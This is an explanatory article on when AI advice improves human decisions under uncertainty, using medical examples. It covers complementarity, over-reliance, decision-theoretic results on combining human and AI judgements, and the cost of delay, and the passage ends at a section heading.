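# When AI advice improves human decisions under uncertainty: complementarity, over-reliance and the cost of delay

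## What it means for advice to help

In AI-assisted decision-making, an automated system advises a person who makes the final decision. The advice may be a recommendation, a risk score, a warning or an explanation. Doctors, judges and lenders all use such systems. According to the American Medical Association's policy page *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, double the 2023 rate, though that figure includes any professional use, not only advice on decisions.

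Suppose a doctor in an emergency department is treating a man who has fallen and hit his head. His scan shows a faint patch that may be blood or nothing, and a program displays "bleed likely" next to the image. She can send him to a neurosurgical unit, send him home, or keep him and scan again in a few hours. A missed bleed could kill him, but a needless transfer would take a bed from another patient. Examining the scan for longer also takes time, and if he is bleeding, the delay could harm him. The cost of delay is the expected harm from each unit of time that passes before anyone acts.

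Asking whether the program helps her can mean three things: whether she decides better with it than without it, whether she and the program together decide better than the program alone, and whether her checking is worth the time it takes.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines two ways advice can improve accuracy. Write H for the share of cases the person gets right alone, A for the share the AI gets right alone, and F for the share of final decisions that are right once the person has seen the advice. Augmentation means F > H, and complementarity means F is greater than both H and A. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines complementarity as performance that neither party can reach individually, and notes that researchers have rarely observed it. A hospital that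 compares its doctors with and without a program is testing only for augmentation, so it could get a good result and never learn that the program alone would have been more accurate.

Even augmentation is not automatic. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows with a model that informative advice can make decisions worse when people neglect the overlap between the evidence behind the advice and their own. For example, the doctor and the program may both be reacting to the same faint patch, and if she counts that as two independent pieces of evidence, she will be too sure.

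Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe what happened in a particular case. Automation bias and algorithm aversion, which people often confuse with them, are tendencies in a person. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount advice because it came from an algorithm. A doctor who accepts "bleed likely" without looking at the scan shows automation bias even when the program is right. A doctor who studies the scan for ten minutes and is then persuaded by a wrong recommendation has over-relied, but may have no bias at all.

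### A thousand scans

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor and the AI each judge whether 1,000 scans show a bleed. Both are right on 620 scans, only the doctor on 130, only the AI on 180, and neither on 70. Alone, the doctor is right on 750 and the AI on 800. She has no reason to change her answer when the AI agrees with her, so its advice can affect her score only on the 310 scans where they disagree. Her reliance level is the share of those 310 scans on which she follows the AI.

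The table compares how two doctors respond when they disagree with the AI. Doctor One follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. Doctor Two follows it in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 50% of those where it is wrong.

| Who is right before the final decision | Scans | Doctor One's right decisions | Doctor Two's right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 620 | 620 | 620 |
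| Only the AI | 180 | 108 | 144 |
| Only the doctor | 130 | 52 | 65 |
| Neither | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 829 |

Doctor One makes 30 more right decisions with the AI than she does alone, but 20 fewer than the AI makes by itself, so she shows augmentation without complementarity. Changing only how often she follows the AI would not get her past it. If she decides when to follow it without judging whether it is right, her score ranges from 750 if she never follows it to 800 if she always does.

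Doctor Two's 829 beats both her own score without advice and the AI's, yet her reliance level is only 67%, not far above Doctor One's. She has some ability to tell good advice from bad. Campagner and colleagues prove that, to beat both scores, her overrides (decisions against the advice) must prevent more errors than they cause, and so must her decisions to give up her own judgement and follow the AI.

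Complementarity can coexist with a great deal of over-reliance. On 65 scans she gave up a right answer for a wrong one, which was half of all the times wrong advice could have misled her. An inspector who looked only at those 65 scans might withdraw the program, and the hospital would then lose 79 right decisions per thousand.

The measured rate of over-reliance depends on the counting method. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object to the traditional method, which scores every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that method Doctor Two over-relies on 135 of 200 wrong recommendations, but this total includes 70 scans that she and the AI both misread, which she would have got wrong without advice. Counting only the answers she changed gives 65 of the other 130. This second method requires a record of the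 person's answer before seeing the advice. Experimenters now usually collect one: Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed asked for an unaided answer first. But the field has not settled on a measure. Ten of the 22 used the traditional one, ten counted changed answers, and two used a third.

Real clinicians show both patterns. In one dataset that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians watched short colonoscopy videos and judged the potential for bleeding, with advice from a simulated AI. They were right 73% of the time alone and 78% with advice, while the AI was right 83% of the time. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 15% of the cases where that could happen. But they under-relied on the AI, keeping their own answer 63% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

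In another set, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips with a real AI tool. The doctors scored 77% alone, the tool scored 73%, and the doctors scored 80% with the tool's advice. When they were right at first and the tool was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 36% of the time, more than twice the rate of the first group. Yet they achieved complementarity and the first group did not. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differed and the second AI was weaker than its users and so easier to beat. Still, it shows that a low rate of over-reliance does not guarantee good decisions.

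All these totals weight every error equally, but a missed bleed is worse than a needless transfer. A doctor who scores 829 could therefore, in principle, do more harm than one who scores 800.

### Who should decide

The main medical associations want a person to stay in charge, with the machine as adviser. The American Medical Association uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology assists people and does not replace them. The World Medical Association (WMA) uses the phrase too. The WMA (2025) requires a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs before they shape care and keep final authority over them. It allows AI to work independently on specific, well-defined tasks, but always under human accountability.

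This position rests partly on a claim about accuracy. When the AMA passed its first policy on the subject, its board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with a human clinician can advance care in a way that "outperforms what either can do alone". A trial can test this claim, which is known as complementarity. The doctor with advice has to outperform both the doctor alone and the AI alone on the same patients.

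The rest of the case is about responsibility, where accuracy matters much less. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They still hold that clinicians must own treatment decisions, because AI cannot weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or answer for the outcome, however accurate it becomes. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) similarly argues that individual tasks will change, while judgement and accountability stay with the physician.

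Accuracy figures can't refute an argument of that kind, but they can show that keeping Doctor One in charge means 20 fewer right decisions per thousand. Evidence for the argument would have to show that accountable doctors prevent harms that a diagnostic score misses, or that patients who knew about the lost accuracy would accept it. The associations do ask the other side for evidence. The WMA wants real-world validation before wide adoption, and Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that AMA delegates voted in 2026 to seek laws requiring autonomous tools to work at the treating physician's direction and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy.

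Other physicians and researchers think the AI should decide once it is reliably better. In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone is likely to beat both the physician and the physician with AI on five cognitive tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that a human who stays involved to correct the AI's errors is likely to make its performance worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists their two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, which they say appears in roughly 75% of studies of the subject and is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, the loss of ability that comes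 from leaving a task to a machine. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

Much of their evidence compares AI with unaided doctors. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on a subset of them. This comparison doesn't show how well doctors would do with the AI's help. In the invented example, the AI leads the unaided doctor by 50 scans, yet Doctor Two still improves on the AI. A direct test of the claim compares the AI alone with doctors who use it. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) cites one such result, a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians who used it. In pooled experiments, too, pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human. Emanuel and colleagues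 make an exception for radiology, where they think AI has not reliably beaten physicians.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, which strengthens the argument about capability, but live trials are still scarce. Two of the four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

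The replies have mostly been about what medicine consists of. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says he does not think performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine. The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone hands it "a curated set of facts", but doubts that it can do without the other things physicians bring.

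In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer Wachter with a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI interviewed the patients, and its treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who had access to them. This is much closer to the right kind of evidence than a written case. However, the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, and the result is evidence against doctors with advice only to the extent that they did.

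Settling the matter for a given task would take a randomised trial on live patients, comparing health outcomes under the AI alone with those under doctors who use it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urges caution, drawing on quality improvement, a field that has traditionally judged care by its structure, processes and outcomes. A diagnostic score is weak evidence about outcomes. The two camps are closer on this than their essays suggest. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that Wachter and Emanuel, together with Alon Bergman, have proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI much as states license doctors.

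A third position is that the person and the AI should have separate roles, rather than the person seeing advice on every case from the start. The researcher Pranav Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists who read images with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount valid findings, so this assistive approach often underperforms. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose separating the roles, and RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes two of their models. In one, the radiologist begins the diagnosis and the AI takes on other work, such as drafting the report. The other is a form of routing in which the AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

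Routing depends on predicting whether the doctor or the AI will be right. If each of the 310 disputed scans went to the party that was right, there would be 930 correct readings in total. Assigning them by coin toss would give 775, fewer than the AI alone. A test of routing should therefore compare its results over all cases, including those no doctor sees, with the results of the AI alone and of doctors who get advice on every case.

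In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), the person decides every case, and the AI offers advice only when it is likely to improve the decision. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this selective advice than with advice on every case. This is good evidence for selective over constant advice, but the comparison doesn't establish whether people with selective advice decide better than the AI alone.

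A simpler version is the answer-first protocol, in which the person commits to a judgement before seeing the advice. W. Michael Brode recommends it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* and wants developers to build it into their software, according to *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026). The trials Bihorac describes provide little evidence so far that it improves accuracy. Seventy US physicians averaged 82% on reasoning when they answered first and 85% when the AI answered first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another 48 physicians, who listened to recorded heart sounds, were no more accurate overall when they committed to their own judgement first.

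In the first of those trials, the AI's answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's list, but in only 3% when it answered first. A doctor who shows the AI her answer may therefore mistake a repetition of it for an independent second opinion. When doctors answer first, the AI also needs to answer without seeing their diagnoses. A fair test of this approach would compare the number of correct answers doctors keep with the number of times they reject correct advice after committing to their own answer. It would also measure the time taken, because every patient has to wait for the doctor's unaided judgement, including those whose scans the program has already read correctly.

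## Theory: when two judgements beat the better one

Free advice cannot hurt a decision-maker who reasons perfectly. Suppose the doctor works out the probability of a bleed from all the information she has, including the program's output, then takes the action with the lowest expected harm. She changes her choice only if, given the output, another action has lower expected harm, so on average the advice either improves her decisions or makes no difference.

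The general result comes from the statistician David Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). One source of information is more informative than another if a person who has the first could imitate the second by adding noise or discarding information. The scan with the program's output is more informative than the scan alone, because the doctor can always discard the output. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Bayesians, people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, always do at least as well with the more informative source, whatever their starting beliefs and the losses they want to avoid.

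The same reasoning protects her against falling below the AI. She has its output, so she could copy it every time. An ideal doctor with advice is therefore at least as accurate as the better of the two alone, and a pair that falls short must be using the advice badly. (The theorem leaves out the time she spends on it.)

Blackwell's guarantee holds only if the doctor picks the best action for each new probability. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies what happens when a fixed rule picks the action instead. In an invented example, 30 of 300 patients have a bleed. With no other information, the doctor gives each patient a 10% chance of a bleed and sends them all home, making 30 mistakes. A program then flags 100 patients, including all 30 with bleeds. A flagged patient has a 30% chance of a bleed, so a doctor who only wanted to be right as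 often as possible would still send everyone home. But her department's protocol requires a transfer above 20%, so she transfers all 100, 70 of them needlessly, and her mistakes rise from 30 to 70. The protocol may be sensible if missing a bleed is worse than transferring a patient needlessly, but on accuracy alone, the program's information made her decisions worse.

Iqbal and Rainforth give the exact condition under which new information never increases the expected loss from a rule like this one, which depends only on the probability. The expected loss, plotted against the probability of a bleed, must form a concave curve, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never rises above it. New information replaces one probability with several that average out to it, so if the curve is concave, the average loss afterwards cannot exceed the loss before. Here the warning replaces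 10% with a mix of 0% and 30%. Under the protocol, the expected error is 10% at a probability of 10%, 0% at 0% and 70% at 30%, so the warning raises the average error from 10% to 23%.

*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that if more information harms a person, that person cannot be a Bayesian who maximises expected benefit. Imperfect reasoning makes harm from advice possible but not inevitable, because under a wide range of flawed updating rules, having some information is still never worse than having none.

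### Why different errors matter more than average accuracy

Even an ideal doctor gains nothing from a program that fails on exactly the same scans as she does. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate how much this matters with an example in which doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 of a grade and the algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are of type 1 and half of type 2, though neither the doctors nor the algorithm needs to be able to distinguish them. For each type, the final error is a weighted average of the doctor's error and the algorithm's, and the weight measures how much the doctor's own judgement counts in the final grade.

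| How the doctor uses the algorithm | Doctor's error (type 1, type 2) | Algorithm's error (type 1, type 2) | Weight on doctor (type 1, type 2) | Average error together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the wrong party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Leans the right way, errors fairly similar | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Leans the right way, errors very different | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

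A doctor who relies on her own judgement where the algorithm is better, and defers to it where it is worse, ends up less accurate than she was alone. Giving more weight to whichever judgement is better for each type of patient cuts the error to 0.53, which is augmentation without complementarity. The bottom row keeps the same weights and the same two averages, but each party is now much better than the other on one type of patient. This change alone makes the pair more accurate than the algorithm.

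Donahue and colleagues turn this into a formula for the case where the algorithm is better on average. The loss from involving the doctor is the gap in average error multiplied by her average weight. Complementarity requires this loss to be smaller than the covariance between her weight and her relative advantage, which measures how much the two rise and fall together from one type of case to another. In the table, the loss is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The covariance is 0.100 in the middle row, so the pair falls 0.025 short of the algorithm, and 0.175 in the bottom row, so the pair beats it by 0.05.

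It follows that complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case. It is also impossible if the doctor gives her own view the same weight everywhere, because she is then just averaging. Doctor One from the previous section does this, following the AI in 60% of disagreements whoever is right. But complementarity is possible even when both parties find the same type of case harder. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, both do worse on type 1, as they might with blurred images, and the pair still gets its error down to 0.45.

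Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity in this model always leaves some group with a higher error than when the doctor works alone. In the bottom row, the doctor's average error for type 2 patients rose from 0.35 when she worked alone to 0.46 when she used the algorithm. The proof assumes that the final error for each type lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's own errors. If every group gained, the algorithm would therefore have to be better than the doctor on all of them, and then the pair couldn't beat the algorithm.

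Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) compared human and machine errors in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories, then used a statistical model to combine their answers and confidence in pairs. The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A network that was less accurate than a person could therefore improve that person's answers more than a second person would.

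Steyvers and colleagues found that a mixed pair of one person and one network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. They calculate that a large gap in accuracy would prevent this even if the correlation between person and network fell to zero.

On the most distorted images, mixed pairs were right 64% of the time when the model had only the two answers, and 75% when it also had both parties' confidence and an estimate of the mistakes each tends to make. But a model combined these judgements, and it had learned how from images with known answers.

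### No fixed rule is safe

A doctor using a new program has no such training. She has her own probability and the program's, and perhaps a rule for combining them, such as averaging them or taking the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask whether any such rule is safe when both parties are calibrated. If the doctor is calibrated, 60% of the scans to which she gives a 60% chance of a bleed have one.

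They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *less* accurate party in every possible set of cases. They prove that a fixed rule can meet even this very low standard only by always deferring to the same party, except when another party is completely certain. Averaging and siding with the more confident party both fail, and an invented set of 240 scans shows how.

| Scans | Doctor's probability of a bleed | Program's probability of a bleed | Truth |
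|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30% | All have a bleed |
| 20 | 60% | 0% | None has |
| 70 | 0% | 30% | None has |
| 30 | 30% | 60% | All have a bleed |
| 20 | 0% | 60% | None has |
| 70 | 30% | 0% | None has |

Both parties are calibrated. The doctor gives 60% to 50 scans, of which 30 have a bleed, and 30% to 100 scans, of which 30 have a bleed. The program gives each probability to the same number of scans, with the same number of bleeds. Each alone reads 190 scans correctly and finds half of the 60 bleeds. But on every scan with a bleed, one gives 60% and the other 30%. The average is 45%, and a doctor who averages the two probabilities never calls a bleed. She gets 180 scans right and misses all 60 bleeds. Siding with the more confident party gives the same result, because 30% is further from an even chance than 60% is.

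Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing cases of this sort. For each party, they take a combination of probabilities on which the rule disagrees with that party, and build a set of cases in which the rule is wrong to disagree. They then combine these sets into one on which the rule does worse than every party.

The exception for certainty exists because a calibrated party who gives 0% or 100% is never wrong, so nothing the other party knows could change the answer. At 95%, the other party's knowledge could matter, since the 5% of failures might all fall on cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest a division of labour based on the exception, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This arrangement is guaranteed to work only if the overriding party is never wrong when certain, which is a demanding condition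 for a doctor or a program.

Two kinds of extra knowledge can make combining judgements work. One is that the judgements are independent of each other, given whether the scan has a bleed. A quarter of the 240 scans have a bleed, so a probability of 60% is strong evidence of a bleed, and even 30% is slight evidence. If the doctor could treat these as separate pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule would give about 66%, and she would call the bleeds that averaging misses. But her judgement and the program's are based on the same image, and nobody can guarantee that they are independent.

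The other is a record of both parties' judgements alongside the truth. Anyone who kept one for these scans would soon notice that 60% from one party and 30% from the other always means a bleed. Steyvers and colleagues' model learns from this kind of record, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts that model to language models, again estimating the correlation between human and machine from data. Routing systems can also learn from such records, and a later section covers tests of them.

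The theorem rules out a guarantee that combining judgements will work, but it doesn't imply that combining them usually fails. It also covers only rules that use nothing beyond the probabilities. A doctor who disagrees with the program can look at the scan again, which may provide more information.

### Who corrects whom

Campagner and colleagues give conditions that apply however the doctor combines her judgement with the AI's. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. Keeping her answer is a good override if she was right and a bad override if she was wrong. Changing it is a good switch if she was wrong and a bad switch if she was right.

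If the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the two conditions from the previous section are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. Good overrides must outnumber bad ones, which makes the pair more accurate than the AI, and good switches must outnumber bad ones, which makes the pair more accurate than the doctor alone. When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the condition on overrides alone is sufficient, because a pair that beats the AI must also beat the doctor.

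Real doctors sometimes change an answer even when the AI agrees with it. Each margin, good minus bad, then has to exceed the number of shared right answers they make wrong minus the number of shared wrong answers they correct.

Campagner and colleagues apply this to seven clinical datasets, all collected with an answer-first protocol. The percentages of answers kept and corrections accepted are calculated from their counts.

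| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Right answers kept against wrong advice | Correct corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 223 (91%) | 46 of 284 (16%) |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 83 (86%) | 71 of 173 (41%) |
| Colonoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 485 (85%) | 376 of 1,025 (37%) |
| Small bowel, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 397 (85%) | 184 of 534 (34%) |
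| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 635 (78%) | 174 of 519 (34%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 50 (90%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,494 (64%) | 827 of 1,078 (77%) |

The top four studies show augmentation without complementarity, and all four fail the condition on overrides. In the knee MRI study, readers made 202 good overrides and 238 bad ones. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI weakens doctors' habit of correcting it, and they warn about over-reliance.

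The counts don't fit that explanation. Doctors worn down in this way would give up right answers when the AI was wrong, but in these four studies they kept between 85% and 91% of them. Instead, they under-relied on the AI, rejecting between 59% and 84% of its correct advice when their own answers were wrong.

If the knee readers had kept all 223 of their right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, they would have made 1,217 correct decisions out of 1,548, still fewer than the AI's 1,242. Accepting 47 more of the 238 corrections they rejected would have put them ahead. Resisting all wrong advice would also have left the heart-trace and colonoscopy groups behind the AI. It would have been enough to beat the AI only in the small-bowel study.

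A stronger AI can still make complementarity harder for doctors to achieve, even if their behaviour doesn't change. It gives them more corrections to accept and fewer errors to catch, so the same behaviour produces more bad overrides and fewer good ones. Doctors in the small-bowel and colitis studies accepted the same share of corrections, 34%, and the colitis group was worse at holding on to right answers. Yet the colitis group achieved complementarity because its AI was weaker than the doctors, so mostly ignoring it did less harm.

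The colorectal group readily followed wrong advice, as described in the previous section, but it also accepted 77% of correct corrections, compared with 16% for the knee readers. Good overrides outnumbered bad ones by 703, and good switches outnumbered bad ones by 287. Following the AI more often helped overall, even though it also led the group to adopt more of the AI's mistakes.

The reason the groups differed is less clear. Doctors accepted most corrections only in the colorectal and spinal studies, which were also the only two to use a real AI tool. But the tasks and the doctors differed too, and the spinal study used only 12 images. Writing down an answer first may also make people slower to abandon it, and none of the seven studies can show what these doctors would have done if the advice had come first.

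Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise a more general objection to judging pairs by complementarity in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Complementarity is a yes-or-no test, so the colitis group's gain of under two percentage points and the spinal group's gain of nine both pass, regardless of how much time and effort each took. Two very poor judges can also pass if they do slightly better together than either does alone. And the test can only be applied once the right answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the program on the scan in front of her. They would still use complementarity in past cases as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable.

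### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong cases

A human-AI pair that scores below the AI alone would have done better by always following the AI's advice. Yet researchers who examine such a pair's errors often find that the person accepted wrong advice in most of them, and so they blame over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

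Doctor One scored 780 on the thousand scans, 20 fewer than the AI, because she overrode it wrongly on 72 scans and rightly on only 52. Her other 148 errors, two thirds of her total of 220, came from accepting wrong advice. These look like over-reliance, but they don't explain why she scored lower than the AI, which would have made the same 148 errors alone.

Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal chooser instead of counting errors. The ideal chooser sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. They split the person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal chooser would lose if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but could choose the best cases for doing so. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

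An ideal chooser who could always tell whether the doctor or the AI is right would judge 930 of the thousand scans correctly, following the AI in 180 of the 310 disagreements. When the AI is right, Doctor Two follows it more often than the other doctor does.

| | Disagreements in which she follows the AI | Best score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
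| Doctor One | 186 | 924 | 780 | 6 | 144 |
| Doctor Two | 209 | 901 | 829 | 29 | 72 |

Doctor One follows the AI almost exactly as often as she should, but nearly all her loss comes from following it on the wrong scans. Telling her to trust it either more or less would not address this problem. Doctor Two follows it too often but still makes better decisions than Doctor One, because she is better at telling good advice from bad.

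The split depends on what the ideal chooser could know. If instead nothing on the scan or the screen could show whether the doctor or the AI was right, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time, for a score of 800. Doctor One's shortfall of 20 would then be entirely reliance loss, from following the AI too rarely. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the ideal score in two ways. One treats the outcomes in the data as fully predictable, which makes the estimate too high, and the other groups similar cases together, which makes it too low.

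The same calculation shows that the knee readers and the colorectal group went wrong in different ways. The knee readers followed the AI in only 67 of 507 disagreements. Compared with a chooser who is always right, they made 217 fewer correct decisions because they followed it too rarely, and 42 fewer because they followed it in the wrong cases. The colorectal group followed it in 1,367 of 2,572 disagreements. They made 289 fewer correct decisions because they followed it somewhat too often, and 502 fewer because they followed it in the wrong cases. These figures pool all the readers in each study and assume the most demanding ideal, but the knee readers followed the AI too rarely on either assumption. The knee readers needed a reason to trust the AI, while the colorectal group had more to gain from help in spotting its mistakes.

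Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, including one in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The pairs achieved complementarity, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that over-reliance had kept explanations from helping further. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI is more likely to be right than they are, and explanations did not significantly reduce it.

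In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even the ideal chooser scored only slightly higher than the AI alone. A failure to find complementarity there is therefore weak evidence about how well people use advice.

The third, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people's reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them tell good advice from bad.

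### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Unlike Blackwell's ideal doctor, a doctor with a newly updated model does not know how its output relates to the truth. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what even a perfectly rational person can do in that position.

In their model a forecaster and an AI each estimate some quantity, and each estimate contains error. She can ask the AI as many questions as she likes, so she knows how its answers relate to hers. Outcomes are expensive to observe, so she doesn't know how closely its answers track the truth. She wants a rule that never does worse than ignoring the AI, whatever its quality turns out to be within the range she considers possible, and that sometimes does better. (Byun and Wilder call this complementarity, but it compares her only with herself unaided, which makes it augmentation.)

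Such a rule exists if she can assume that the AI's answers have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and that its errors are not positively correlated with hers. She first removes from the AI's estimate whatever she could have predicted from her own. Under these assumptions, the remainder points towards the truth on average, so she can safely move her estimate a little in that direction.

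Safety is harder to achieve if the AI's errors may be positively correlated with hers. For squared error, in the basic version of the model with normally distributed errors, a safe rule exists exactly when c is less than s × u. Here s is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the AI's answers and the truth, c is the largest she considers possible between its errors and hers, and u is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. The better her own estimates are, the less shared error she can safely tolerate. If s is 0.5, for example, c must be below 0.3 for a forecaster whose estimates are 60% noise, but below 0.1 for one whose estimates are 20% noise.

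The difficulty arises only because she does not know how the AI's answers relate to the truth. If she did, she could benefit from any useful information in them that her own estimate lacked, even if her errors and the AI's were positively correlated. Her caution about an unfamiliar AI can therefore be rational, and an observer who later calculates how much she could have gained is using knowledge she did not have.

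Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, models that OpenAI has since superseded. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data, and 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments. The ForecastBench correlation may be so high partly because an event that nobody could foresee pushes both errors in the same direction. Even so, both correlations are positive, which makes it harder for a combined forecast to beat the better of the human and AI forecasts.

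Changing the AI's instructions to make its errors differ more from the human's turned the correlation between their errors negative in only 1 of 12 combinations of instruction and task. In that case, the AI was told to argue against the obvious answer on the survey experiments, and the safe rule cut squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecast alone. On ForecastBench, the same instruction halved the correlation to 0.50, but the safe rule gained almost nothing.

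## Theory: what checking and waiting cost

Blackwell's theorem does not account for the time and effort it takes to get information. The emergency doctor needs time to learn more, which a bleeding patient may not have, and missing a bleed does more harm than a needless transfer. She therefore has to weight the probability of each error by the harm it would do, and compare that with the harm that could come from waiting to find out more.

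### The threshold for acting

Suppose she must decide now, and can only transfer the man or send him home. Write q for the probability that he is bleeding. If she transfers him, her expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. If she sends him home, it is q times the cost of a miss. Transferring him is cheaper when

q > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

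If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for transfer is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. She should transfer a man whose risk is above that, even if he is probably fine.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* *The threshold model revisited* describes their model, which compares the value of four outcomes: treatment or no treatment, for a patient with or without the disease. In this model, the harm from missing a case is the benefit the patient would have gained from treatment, which may be much less than the total harm of the disease. If a neurosurgical unit could do nothing for this kind of bleed, even certainty about the diagnosis would not justify the transfer.

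The same formula can justify acting quickly or waiting for more certainty. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example of each. Clinicians may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill and needs quick action, but they want near certainty before giving toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, generally favours leaving such costs to the user rather than having developers build them into an AI. A calibrated probability lets each user apply her own threshold, whereas a system trained on one set of costs may stop distinguishing between cases that another user would treat differently. He makes an exception for users who would find it too much mental effort to turn a probability into a decision. A label such as "bleed likely" depends on a threshold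 that somebody has already chosen. If the program displays the label only above 50%, a doctor whose own threshold is 10% gets no warning about a patient at 30%.

### Wrong advice that is worth following

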